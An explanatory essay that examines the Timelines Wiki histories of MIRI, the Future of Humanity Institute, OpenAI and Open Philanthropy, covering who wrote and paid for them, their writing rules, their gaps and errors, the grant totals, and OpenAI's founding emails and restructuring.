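# The Timelines Wiki histories of MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy

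## Who makes the timelines, who pays, and the rules for writing them

The Timelines Wiki is a public website of dated event lists on subjects including Bitcoin, immunology and the Bay Area's rapid transit system. The main part of each page is a table called the full timeline, where each row gives one event's date, type, description and footnotes. A shorter table above it, called the big picture, usually summarises the events by period. Several pages cover organisations that work on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) or fund it.

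The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit founded in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

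### The writers and their sponsor

Issa Rice started the wiki in 2017 and hosts it. He began the MIRI page that June and the FHI and OpenAI pages in February 2018. The other main writer is Sebastián Sánchez. Vipul Naik provides most of the money, reviews pages and occasionally adds material.

The project grew out of paid writing for Wikipedia. Vipul Naik writes in *Contract work* that he began paying Rice and Alex K. Chen in 2015, and that by December 2021 he had paid about $175,000 in total for contract work of every kind. Sánchez was an early recruit. An update to *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, a call for contributors, credits him with a timeline of cholera. The Wikipedia work stopped in early 2017. In Naik's public record of his payments to Rice, a note on an entry for 3 March mentions a "shutdown of contract work". On 20 March Rice earned $200 for moving timelines from Wikipedia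 to the new wiki.

The same record gives the price of individual pages.

| Page | Version paid for | Payer | Payment | Size of that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 15 July 2017 | Naik | $250 | 74,234 bytes |
| MIRI (update) | 24 February 2018 | Naik | $25 | 89,249 bytes |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 9 February 2018 | Naik | $50 | 19 rows |
| FHI | 18 March 2018 | Alex Flint | $300 | 150 rows |
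| OpenAI | 8 May 2018 | Naik | $100 | 37 rows |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 May 2018 | Naik | $30 | 11 rows |
| Foundational Research Institute | 16 July 2018 | Naik | $50 | 19 rows |

The pages with a row count cost between $2 and $3 a row. The hours column in the record is blank for all of these pages, so an hourly rate can't be calculated from it. The page fees understate the cost of the work because Naik also paid Rice a stipend, which was $1,500 in all but one month from March 2017 to April 2018. According to a note on another page, a timeline of electricity adoption, the stipend covered the background reading.

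None of the four organisations appears among those that paid Rice. The closest case is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that has given money to MIRI. It paid Rice $593.85 in 2019, the year after he wrote its timeline.

Naik paid for the MIRI history, expanded it and later reviewed it. A note in the payment record excludes his additions from Rice's fee. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists its own public circulation on 14 July 2017 under the event type "Outside review". As far as money goes, the payment record supports that label, since MIRI paid Rice nothing.

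This overlap of roles hardly matters for the date of a workshop or a figure from a tax form, because a reader can follow the footnote. It matters more for the page's judgments. For example, according to its big picture table, Luke Muehlhauser, director from 2011 to 2015, would get credit for "significantly turning MIRI around". A reader should want a second source before repeating that judgment.

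Naik's published criticism of the MIRI page pushes against flattering MIRI. In *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Vipul (2024) reviewed additions by a later writer, Hith, and complained of a "triumphalist PR tone" and of descriptions that read like ChatGPT's. He suspected that MIRI's weight in the AI safety conversation had declined, and asked how the page could show this or convince him that he was wrong. He also suggested covering the controversies around a former member of staff. His reviews of the OpenAI page are public too. However, these reviews reflect one man's judgement, and he provides most of the funding for the timelines.

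### How a page gets made

Vipul Naik has a say in timelines while they are being planned. On one writer's list of planned pages at the Timelines Wiki, a timeline of mycology has the note "Agreed on 30 April 2018", and the "To propose" heading has an instruction to Naik on how to mark the entries.

*Representativeness of events in timelines*, one of several Timelines Wiki "meta pages" that set out how the writers should work, says that most timelines then grow organically. The writer reads relevant sources, adds the dated events, follows the references, runs searches on what turns up, and repeats the process. According to the same page, this procedure favors events that are easy to find and have a definite date. A slow change of mind among the staff, unlike a blog post, has no date, and it enters the record only if somebody wrote about it.

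Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* leaves the exact test for including a row up to each page. As of August 2022, the page about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation included an individual grant only if it was at least $50 million. A stated threshold keeps out clutter and helps readers see what the page is for. For example, a page that includes every new organisation but no incremental updates is a history of entrants. Stated criteria also help when one editor hands a page to another.

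The MIRI page still had no written criteria in December 2024, when Naik asked for them a second time. Users have to infer them from the rows, as Hith had to when he took over.

The guidelines also limit the length of a full timeline. Writers should start thinking about stopping at 300 rows, and 500 is a soft upper limit, past which it probably makes sense to split off part of the page. These numbers are based on how much a reader can take in and how large a page browsers and the wiki's editing software can conveniently handle. The FHI timeline had 150 rows in March 2018, well within the limit.

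Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* sets the standard that a reader should be able to understand each row without opening the sources or reading any other row. The writer therefore has to identify people by their claims to fame and give the background and motives. The text also has to make sense however the table is sorted, because readers can order it by event type as well as by date, and a phrase like "the previous row" would then refer to the wrong row.

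Rows are written in the present tense, with "would" for later events. In the MIRI page's row for 2007, Ben Goertzel "becomes director of research" and "would go on to lead work on OpenCog", a software project that officially started in 2008. Under the guidelines, writers should explain an event's significance even if it became clear only afterwards, so a row dated 2007 mixes what happened that year with hindsight. Readers need to separate the two before using a row as evidence of what people knew at the time.

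The writers also try to correct for one-sided sources. The guidelines give the example of GiveWell's page of quotations about itself, which includes a suggestion from the book *Half the Sky* that donors consider GiveWell. The quotation is accurate, but reviews of the book show that it also recommended Charity Navigator, a rival evaluator that GiveWell had criticised. A timeline row that names both describes GiveWell's standing at the time more accurately.

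Each row needs enough footnotes to verify every concrete fact in it. These must include the primary document where there is one, such as the newspaper article itself or an archived copy. Book citations need page numbers. Writers may also cite blog posts and forum threads from the time to show how people reacted.

However, primary documents are often the organisation's own. On the MIRI page, a single footnote citing MIRI's news page supports the claims that MIRI hired an executive director in 2004, moved to California in 2005 and gained the investor Peter Thiel as an adviser in 2006. The news page is good evidence for dates, but it gives only MIRI's account of motives.

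A page may also begin before its subject was founded. MIRI's has ten rows before the one for its founding in July 2000, starting with the birth of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1979 and continuing with his early essays and mailing lists. These rows show that the ideas and much of the audience existed before the institute did.

### What an official history would leave out

The writers want a timeline to differ from the account an organisation gives of itself. Under their guidelines, a good timeline has "rows that the subject would never include about itself". Some of these rows record events too small for an official history, such as the registration of a domain name, the first post on a blog or the opening of a mailing list. The MIRI page has rows for the purchase of flare.org in 2001, a programming language MIRI later cancelled, and its website's several changes of address. Such events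 have definite dates and can show when a project began, sometimes well before anyone announced it.

The writers also look for the first time an organisation mentioned a topic, even if it published nothing formal on the subject until years later. They draw more on blogs and mailing lists than official histories do, and they include competitors, surrounding events and outside criticism. For example, the MIRI page has a row for the May 2012 essay in which Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, where he then worked, did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

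The timelines leave out most donations and staff changes, and readers who don't know this will draw wrong conclusions. The Donations List Website records donations and documents about donors and recipients, while Org Watch records who works where. Both databases are meant to be as complete as the available data and labour allow. A timeline includes only the more important staff changes and donations that were large enough to affect the organisation or informative in some other way, such as through what the donor wrote about the gift. Hundreds of routine grants would make other events hard to find, and a database handles them better.

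Because the databases work by tags, they also include items that wouldn't merit a row in the timeline. MIRI's page on the Donations List Website lists a post about where another charity's staff were donating in 2017, because one person in it mentions MIRI in one sentence. MIRI's page on Org Watch includes a comment by someone who had applied for jobs at several organisations.

So if the MIRI timeline has no row for a grant or a resignation, that is no evidence that it didn't happen, and the databases are the place to look. But they are not an independent check, because the same small group of people built the databases and the Timelines Wiki, and could easily have copied a mistake from one to another. Vipul Naik's list of payments to Rice includes $4,332.75 for the Donations List Website, $1,795.04 for Org Watch and $5,848.75 for the Timelines Wiki.

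### Why counting rows does not work

According to the wiki, a page's rows are not a representative sample of what happened unless the page states otherwise. Readers therefore can't use them to tell, in the wiki's example, whether an organisation did more things in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017. The MIRI page includes the same question in a list of those readers cannot answer from it.

The number of rows for each year on the MIRI page depends partly on how events are grouped. Each of the institute's research workshops from late 2012 onwards has its own row, so years with more workshops have more rows. But 75 interviews and conversations that MIRI conducted in 2013 and 2014 share a single row. If Rice had listed them separately, those two years would have far more rows than the others, even though MIRI's activity would have been the same.

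Pages that list every instance of something are an exception. Rice's timeline of publications by the researcher Carl Shulman was meant to include all the nontrivial ones up to the time of writing, so readers can use it to tell whether Shulman published more in 2006–2010 or in 2011–2015. None of the organisation histories is a complete list of this kind. Their writers use rules of thumb, such as asking experts what is missing or merging similar lists, and have no formal test of coverage.

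Comparing two pages by length is even worse, because different people wrote them to different standards and may have stopped at different stages. An organization that publishes more can also end up with fewer publications on its page. The wiki's example is a pair of American think tanks. The Niskanen Center had published only a handful of reports and articles, so Rice included all the major ones. The Ludwig von Mises Institute had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles, with no clear sign of which mattered, so he left publications out altogether in the first round of work.

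The pages on AI organisations are just as uneven. In the first half of 2018 Rice delivered 150 rows on FHI, an academic centre, and 24 on Google Brain, one of the largest AI laboratories. The row counts match the budgets ($300 and $75) much better than they match the importance of the two organisations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, about a small group that studies future suffering, is one of the thinner pages. Its big picture table has column headings but no rows. Yet the full timeline starts seven years before the group's founding in 2013, with Brian Tomasik's essays and the registration of the domain he put them on, and it includes a Facebook poll about what to call the new organisation. Rice followed the house rules on origins and "firsts" but didn't write a summary. The page is usable as a source on how the group began, but much less so on what happened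 to it later.

### Who cites them

Other reference works also cite the timelines, and the page they use is the one on MIRI. An online bibliography lists it as Rice (2017), *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dated 30 June. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cites it in its wiki entry on the institute. It is also the third reference in doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an article that appears to be a copy of Wikipedia's. If so, Wikipedia has also cited the timeline, which comes from a wiki that began with material moved off Wikipedia.

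## What the timelines record about MIRI, FHI and their funders

Sorting MIRI's timeline by event type is the quickest way to find out about MIRI's aims or finances, because it groups the Mission rows together and the Financial rows together. According to the coverage note on Timelines Wiki's MIRI page, focused coverage ends in November 2021.

### MIRI's aims, leaders and strategy

MIRI's purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Mission rows, which cite its yearly US tax returns (Form 990). "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that is safe and good for people. In 2007 the purpose became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and to build up a research community. In 2010 MIRI stated that it aimed to develop "the theory and particulars" of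 safe self-improving AI, and mentioned humanity's survival for the first time. From 2013 it aimed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", whoever builds it.

Over thirteen years, MIRI went from planning to build a superhuman AI to trying to make sure that one turns out well, but it kept the older plan as a fallback. The last item in its 2013 mission statement is to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary. MIRI used the same statement in 2014 and 2015. The timeline has no Mission rows after 2015, so a reader has to open the tax forms for later years.

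The Staff rows list MIRI's successive leaders. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director, and in March 2004 it announced Tyler Emerson in that role. Emerson left in early 2009, around the time that Michael Vassar introduced himself as president. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Vassar left in 2012 to start a medical advice company. Nate Soares attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and was on the staff by March 2014. He succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015 and was still in charge at the end of the timeline's focused coverage.

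The timeline has four Strategy rows up to November 2021. In the first, from April 2013, Muehlhauser announces that MIRI will do less public outreach and turn its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Rows of other types show that this change was already well under way. MIRI had held its first workshop on logic and probability in November 2012. The sale of its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, became public that December, and the institute took its present name in January 2013.

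The second Strategy row is from July 2017, when MIRI said it would do relatively little work for a year on its agenda for making machine learning systems safe, because two researchers had left and a third was on leave. A reader who sorts by Strategy will see this retreat but not the agenda's launch in July 2016, because that row has no event type. Neither does the row for the 2013 name change, so the unlabelled rows are worth looking through too.

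In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", and described the new directions only in outline. But Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who had just joined, told an online audience that his own work would stay open, and that he felt more pressure to do it well because people might judge all of MIRI by it. Outsiders could not see most of MIRI's work for two years. They next learned about it in December 2020, when Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, wrote that progress on the directions begun in 2017 had been slow and that MIRI felt it needed to change course.

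The page also has a table of how often MIRI's name appears on Google Scholar, with 6 mentions in 2012, 29 in 2013 and 138 in 2020. The search was only for the new name, so the counts before 2013 miss everything written about the institute under the old one. The jump in 2013 may therefore owe less to the turn to research than it appears to. The growth after 2013 isn't affected.

### The 2009 theft

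Two Financial rows for 2009 describe a theft from MIRI but differ on who was responsible. One quotes that year's tax form, which attributes the "misappropriation of assets" to a contractor and dates its discovery to November 2009. The other attributes the theft of $118,803 to two former employees, citing a July 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. Its footnotes quote a comment that puts the theft in 2010 and a local police log from December 2009 about an arrest over a loss of $51,000.

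The theft could not have happened in 2010, because the police made an arrest for it in 2009. The other differences are harder to resolve. The $51,000 may have been one person's share, or all that the police knew about at the time. MIRI may have used "contractor" on the form for someone it later called an employee. The footnotes quote the sources so that readers can see that they differ.

Amy Willey Labenz, the intern who uncovered the theft, became chief compliance officer in December 2009. By July 2012 MIRI had won court judgments for the full amount stolen but had recovered only several thousand dollars. The stolen sum was large for the institute, whose 2006 fundraiser had relied on Peter Thiel to match donations up to $100,000.

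### Fundraisers and cryptocurrency

The timeline records that MIRI's 2017 fundraiser raised $2.5 million from over 300 donors. The 2018 fundraiser raised $951,817 from 348 donors, above its main target of $500,000, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* has eight possible reasons for the fall, and the timeline row summarises all of them:

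- Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017.
- Some donors disliked the nondisclosure policy, or felt they had too little published work to judge.
- A change in US tax law led some people to alter the size and timing of their gifts.
- There was one campaign in which an outside funder matched donations, compared with three the year before.
- MIRI had grown, so some donors may have thought that extra money would now achieve less.
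- The totals depend on between one and four large donors a year, and in 2019 nobody gave over $100,000.
- Some supporters who used to earn money in order to donate it had moved to working on the problems directly.
- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, so some had already given in 2017 and 2018.

MIRI didn't know how much each of these mattered, but its figures give some indication. In 2017 the largest gift was $763,970 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That is more than the entire 2019 fundraiser raised, so cryptocurrency and large donors probably explain much of the drop from 2017. They explain the drop of about $350,000 from 2018 to 2019 less well, because holders of cryptocurrency gave only about $57,000 in 2018, or about 6% of that year's total.

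MIRI ran no formal fundraiser in 2020. In May 2021 it received two gifts worth nearly $20 million in total, which it announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. Buterin gave ether worth $4,378,159. MIRI didn't hold another fundraiser until December 2025, when it raised $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

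The timeline's row for the 2021 gifts matches the announcement to the dollar, but the timeline has no row for the $1.01 million that the same anonymous investor gave MIRI in 2017. The row for July 2017 cites a MIRI post called "Updates to the research team, and a major donation", but the row's description mentions only the research team.

### Adding up Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy began in late 2011 as GiveWell Labs. According to the EA Forum, it took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, became independent of GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" around December 2019.

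In the write-up of its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy said that years of informal conversations with the institute had contributed to its decision to investigate the risks of advanced AI, which later became one of its focus areas. The MIRI timeline lists several conversations with Holden Karnofsky between 2011 and 2014. He nonetheless criticized the institute in an essay in May 2012.

The timeline has four Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI itself.

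| Date | Amount in the timeline | Main reasons Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research, but uncertainty about that verdict and credit for MIRI's early work |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | A very positive review of one result, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach |
| February 2019 | $2,112,500 | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee set the amount |
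| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | The same again |

The 2016 row quotes the funder as having "multiple reasons" for the grant but gives none of them. The grant page explains them at length and describes the review behind them. MIRI picked five recent pieces of work, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed most of them. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. They were not impressed, and Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It therefore decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years.

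The outside academics did not see the fifth piece, a result on "logical induction", because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. The result concerned how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. A year later it was the main reason Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant, after receiving a glowing review of it from a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but it now saw a better case that the work might be extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

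For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the arguments and said the amount came from the combined judgments of its committee for effective altruism support. The size of the last two grants is therefore weak evidence of whether the funder had changed its mind about the research.

The four amounts add up to $14,066,250. But according to the EA Forum, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy as of July 2022. The funder's records explain the difference:

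- The 2019 grant is now $2,652,500, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The funder added money in November 2019, which by subtraction was $540,000. The timeline's footnote has a retrieval date of 14 September 2019, so the row was correct when the writer checked it, and nobody updated it afterwards.
- Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a project to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* dates this to June 2018. The timeline has no row for it.

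With these two additions the total is $14,756,250, which fits the Forum's figure. One copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list of donors, has $14,758,050, only $1,800 more. (A newer copy has $15,925,143, so the sum holds only for the period up to about 2022.)

This sum would be wrong if it included the $100,000 and later $50,000 that Open Philanthropy paid via MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The total would then be about $14.9 million, which doesn't match MIRI's list. The sum would also be wrong if it used the 2020 figure from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, which gives only that foundation's share, $6,243,750. The timeline credits the other $1.46 million to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. But MIRI (2020) explained in an update to its announcement that Open Philanthropy had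 dropped the partnership with Delo and that other funders had paid instead. The timeline still names the wrong donor, although the size of the grant didn't change.

The timeline is much less complete for MIRI's smaller funders. It lists two grants, totaling $150,000, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations. According to the EA Forum, MIRI received over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. The Forum also credits nearly $900,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The timeline's rows for that fund's recommendations total $883,000, but only $20,000 of this was the fund's own money. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who worked on Skype, gave $823,000, and Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple cryptocurrency, gave $40,000.

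### FHI from 2005 to early 2018

FHI opened in June 2005 as part of a new school at Oxford, now called the Oxford Martin School, funded by the futurist James Martin. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin pledged another $50 million in March 2009 on condition that other donors matched it, and they did. The resulting $100 million was for the whole school, and no row gives FHI's share. A reader who sorts for Financial rows will miss the two rows about Martin's money, which are labeled "Founding" and "Funding Expansion".

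Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI throughout, named three lines of work in a speech at its founding: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying very large questions. According to the big picture table, the last two seem to dominate the later periods. The rows confirm that work on enhancement declined. Between 2006 and early 2011 they list workshops, papers and books on improving human abilities, and a 2009 paper on cognitive enhancement was FHI's most cited article by 2011. *Enhancing Human Capacities*, from March 2011, is the last book or paper on the subject in the period.

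FHI's focus then shifted to AI. It held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and another on the risks of artificial general intelligence in December 2012. In November 2013 it hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by MIRI, probably the one that the MIRI page lists for 23–29 November without a location. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, came out in 2014. In 2015 FHI set up a research centre on AI strategy, and around the end of 2017 it started a programme on AI governance. The big picture table has no entry for the years between 2015 and 2021.

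The new research fellows' work shows the same shift. Of the four researchers who joined in 2006, Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement, Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel on ethical theory, while Anders Sandberg built the website for a project on enhancement. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, who arrived in 2011 and 2012, worked on AI. Owain Evans joined in 2015, and the timeline lists papers on machine learning after that. In a note at the bottom of the page, the writer asks whether Evans's arrival started FHI's work in that area. The timeline's entries are consistent with this but can't prove it.

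Other fellows who joined FHI in 2015 and 2016 worked on subjects besides AI: population ethics, biosecurity, and systemic risk, the last in a joint project with the insurer Amlin. The page is supposed to include every research fellow, but the list looks incomplete. Toby Ord and Jan Leike appear in other rows as FHI researchers but have no Staff row. Many rows also lack a departure date, so readers can't work out from them how many people FHI employed in a given year.

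On money, the Financial rows are vague before 2015. FHI reported "about 10" private donations for 2008–2010, for example, and the row gives no amounts. After that Timelines Wiki has these grants:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.5 million | The new centre on AI strategy |
| September 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Bostrom's research on AI safety and existential risk |
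| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | Piers Millett's work on biosecurity |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $1,995,425 | General support |
| September 2017 | Effective Altruism Grants | £15,000 | Gregory Lewis's research on biological risks |

The July 2015 round also included a grant to Evans for a project on inferring human values, but the row doesn't list the amount. Open Philanthropy's two grants to FHI total $2,111,077, about half of what it awarded MIRI in the same two years.

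FHI's Staff rows show that Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, had been a research fellow at FHI until November 2014. Dewey, who spent those 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, had also been a research fellow there. Both therefore knew the subject well before they judged MIRI's work, but they had worked at an institute that had hosted MIRI's workshops and competed with MIRI for some of the same donors.

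## What the OpenAI timeline records and how it was reviewed

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, about twice its total grants to MIRI up to 2022. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* has a row for the grant, which also put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work. The row lists two critics. One of them, Maciej Cegłowski, objected to Karnofsky's personal ties to the people he was funding, but his objection appears only in a quotation in a footnote.

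The page began with 37 rows, and by June 2026 it had about 270,000 characters and 423 footnotes. Its last row, and its only one for 2026, is for 31 March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation. It has rows for Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI but none for the trial, which was already under way when Field described the exhibits in The Verge article *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

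Unlike the MIRI page, the OpenAI page has written inclusion criteria. They cover most of OpenAI's blog posts, its products and partnerships, and the arrival or departure of people who had a large effect on it. Readers interested in OpenAI's structure can sort for "Reorganization", but that category has only three rows, and the firing of chief executive Sam Altman is under "Team".

### The founding emails

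Twenty-seven rows have the event type "Team discussion". Most summarise private emails involving OpenAI's founders: Musk, who runs Tesla; Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe; and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Twenty-six of the 27 rows cite *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit or that OpenAI published in March and December 2024. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself in court, and it made an argument in the title of one post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

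The rows are a useful index to the emails but a poor substitute for reading them. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". According to the row, they discussed how inevitable AI was and how to make it safe. Altman's email also gave a competitive motive. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The row describes Musk as "emphasizing governance and safety measures", but his replies, in full, were "Probably worth a conversation" and "Agree on all".

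That November, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. The row mentions only "revising incentive structures", so a reader won't learn from it that Musk, who sued OpenAI in 2024 over its shift toward profit, had suggested a for-profit company before OpenAI existed.

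The rows on pay follow the emails more closely. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make the staff huge counteroffers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Brockman asked for advice on two candidates. OpenAI's standard offer was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while Andrew Tulloch was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook and Ian Goodfellow $765,000 at Google, much of it in stock. The timeline's row on this exchange omits these figures. Musk told Brockman to go higher, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". A later row records that OpenAI paid Goodfellow $800,000 and Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016.

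A more serious omission is an exchange between the founders about openness. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, because an unscrupulous group could use published research to build something unsafe. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI but "it's totally OK to not share the science", and that sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". The timeline does include Brockman's statement to Wired in March 2016 that OpenAI might one day withhold dangerous technology. Its row for OpenAI Gym, a free software toolkit from April 2016, attributes the later retreat from openness to commercial pressure. That pressure may well have mattered, but the founders had a safety argument for secrecy before OpenAI had anything to sell.

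The row on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, wrongly describes the founders' emails about pay and DeepMind as a reaction to the match. The founders wrote those emails earlier, in December and February. The row's only footnote is a newspaper report on the match.

The rows for 2017 cover a fight over control. By July Brockman and Sutskever were considering a for-profit structure to pay for computing power. Musk wanted control of it, they feared an AI dictatorship, and he withdrew his funding. By 22 September they had gone back to the nonprofit. The row for 4 September contradicts itself by giving Musk both a majority of the board and at most 25% of its seats. The timeline also omits Sutskever's estimate from that summer, published by OpenAI, that artificial general intelligence would need less than $10 billion of hardware. A later row records that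 OpenAI agreed in September 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle.

Some summaries also present a founder's claim as fact. In the row for October 2022, Musk "points out" that he provided most of OpenAI's seed funding. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's own figures, which are less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By those figures his share was under a third, though his claim could still be true if he meant only the earliest money.

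### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

The emails are most useful for showing how early OpenAI planned its for-profit company. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that OpenAI was exploring investment with capped returns, and in April she told him that it would use a subsidiary. OpenAI announced the result, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The row for that day includes the nonprofit board's control of the company but not the cap of 100 times the investment, which is in a separate summary by year. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

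The row for 29 December 2020 lists eight people who left OpenAI. They include Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, who went on to co-found the rival laboratory Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). According to the row, observers widely attribute the departures to disagreements over the pace and safety of OpenAI's commercialisation. The footnotes are a LessWrong post and OpenAI's own announcement, which are thin support for a claim about why people left.

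The timeline lists Altman's firing under 18 November 2023, though the board fired him on the 17th, and his return under 22 November. The board said it had lost confidence in him but did not say why. Employees, investors and Microsoft pressed for his return, and several directors resigned. The writer concludes that commercial stakeholders held the real power over OpenAI's leadership, which is a fair reading of such a quick reversal. The same rows describe OpenAI's next step as a move to become a "fully for-profit company" with a weaker nonprofit board, but the outcome was more complicated.

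In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a public purpose as well as shareholders. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that its stake was worth about $130 billion. The timeline's row matches this account and also records that the stake is 26% and that the nonprofit appoints the board. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion, which implies a total of about $500 billion. The nonprofit's 26% would then be worth about $130 billion, the same as Taylor's figure.

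The row leaves out two terms of the deal. The nonprofit gets more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to Taylor, and Microsoft lost its exclusive cloud rights, according to Fortune. The row also describes the restructuring as closing the "governance chapter" behind the 2023 crisis. That is premature, because the nonprofit's board also had legal control in 2023 and still had to take Altman back.

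The top of the page is out of date. Its introduction still describes OpenAI as a nonprofit with a subsidiary called OpenAI Limited Partnership. Neither the big picture table nor the summary for 2025 mentions the restructuring. The yearly summaries list a switch to a for-profit model in both 2019 and 2023.

### Naik's reviews

Vipul Naik commented on the timeline four times between July 2023 and October 2024. In his first review, on *Talk:Timeline of OpenAI*, he called it "pretty good as a standalone timeline". A month later he reread it to confirm that the writers had made his changes, and asked for more. Ticks on the talk page show which requests the writers consider done.

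| Date | Request | Tick | The page in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Explain that many research papers have no row | Yes | The inclusion criteria explain it |
| July 2023 | Add a coverage note | Yes | The text has none |
| July 2023 | Add Altman's testimony to the US Senate | Yes | Has a row |
| July 2023 | Connect the ChatGPT Plus subscription with GPT-4 | Yes | The GPT-4 row does so |
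| August 2023 | Use the present tense throughout | Yes | Some past tense remains |
| August 2023 | Expand the row on Amodei's departure | Yes | Names eight people |
| August 2023 | Mention the founding of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center | Yes | Only Anthropic's founding is there |
| September 2024 | Mention Altman's return | Yes | Has a row |
| September 2024 | Combine the two reasons for Musk's departure | No | Still in separate rows |
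| October 2024 | Cover the scaling hypothesis | Yes | Has two rows |

The missing half of the August 2023 request matters because Christiano started the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, and the page has a row on the centre's safety tests of GPT-4 in March 2023. Without his name there, readers can't tell that the founder of this outside tester had worked at OpenAI until about two years earlier.

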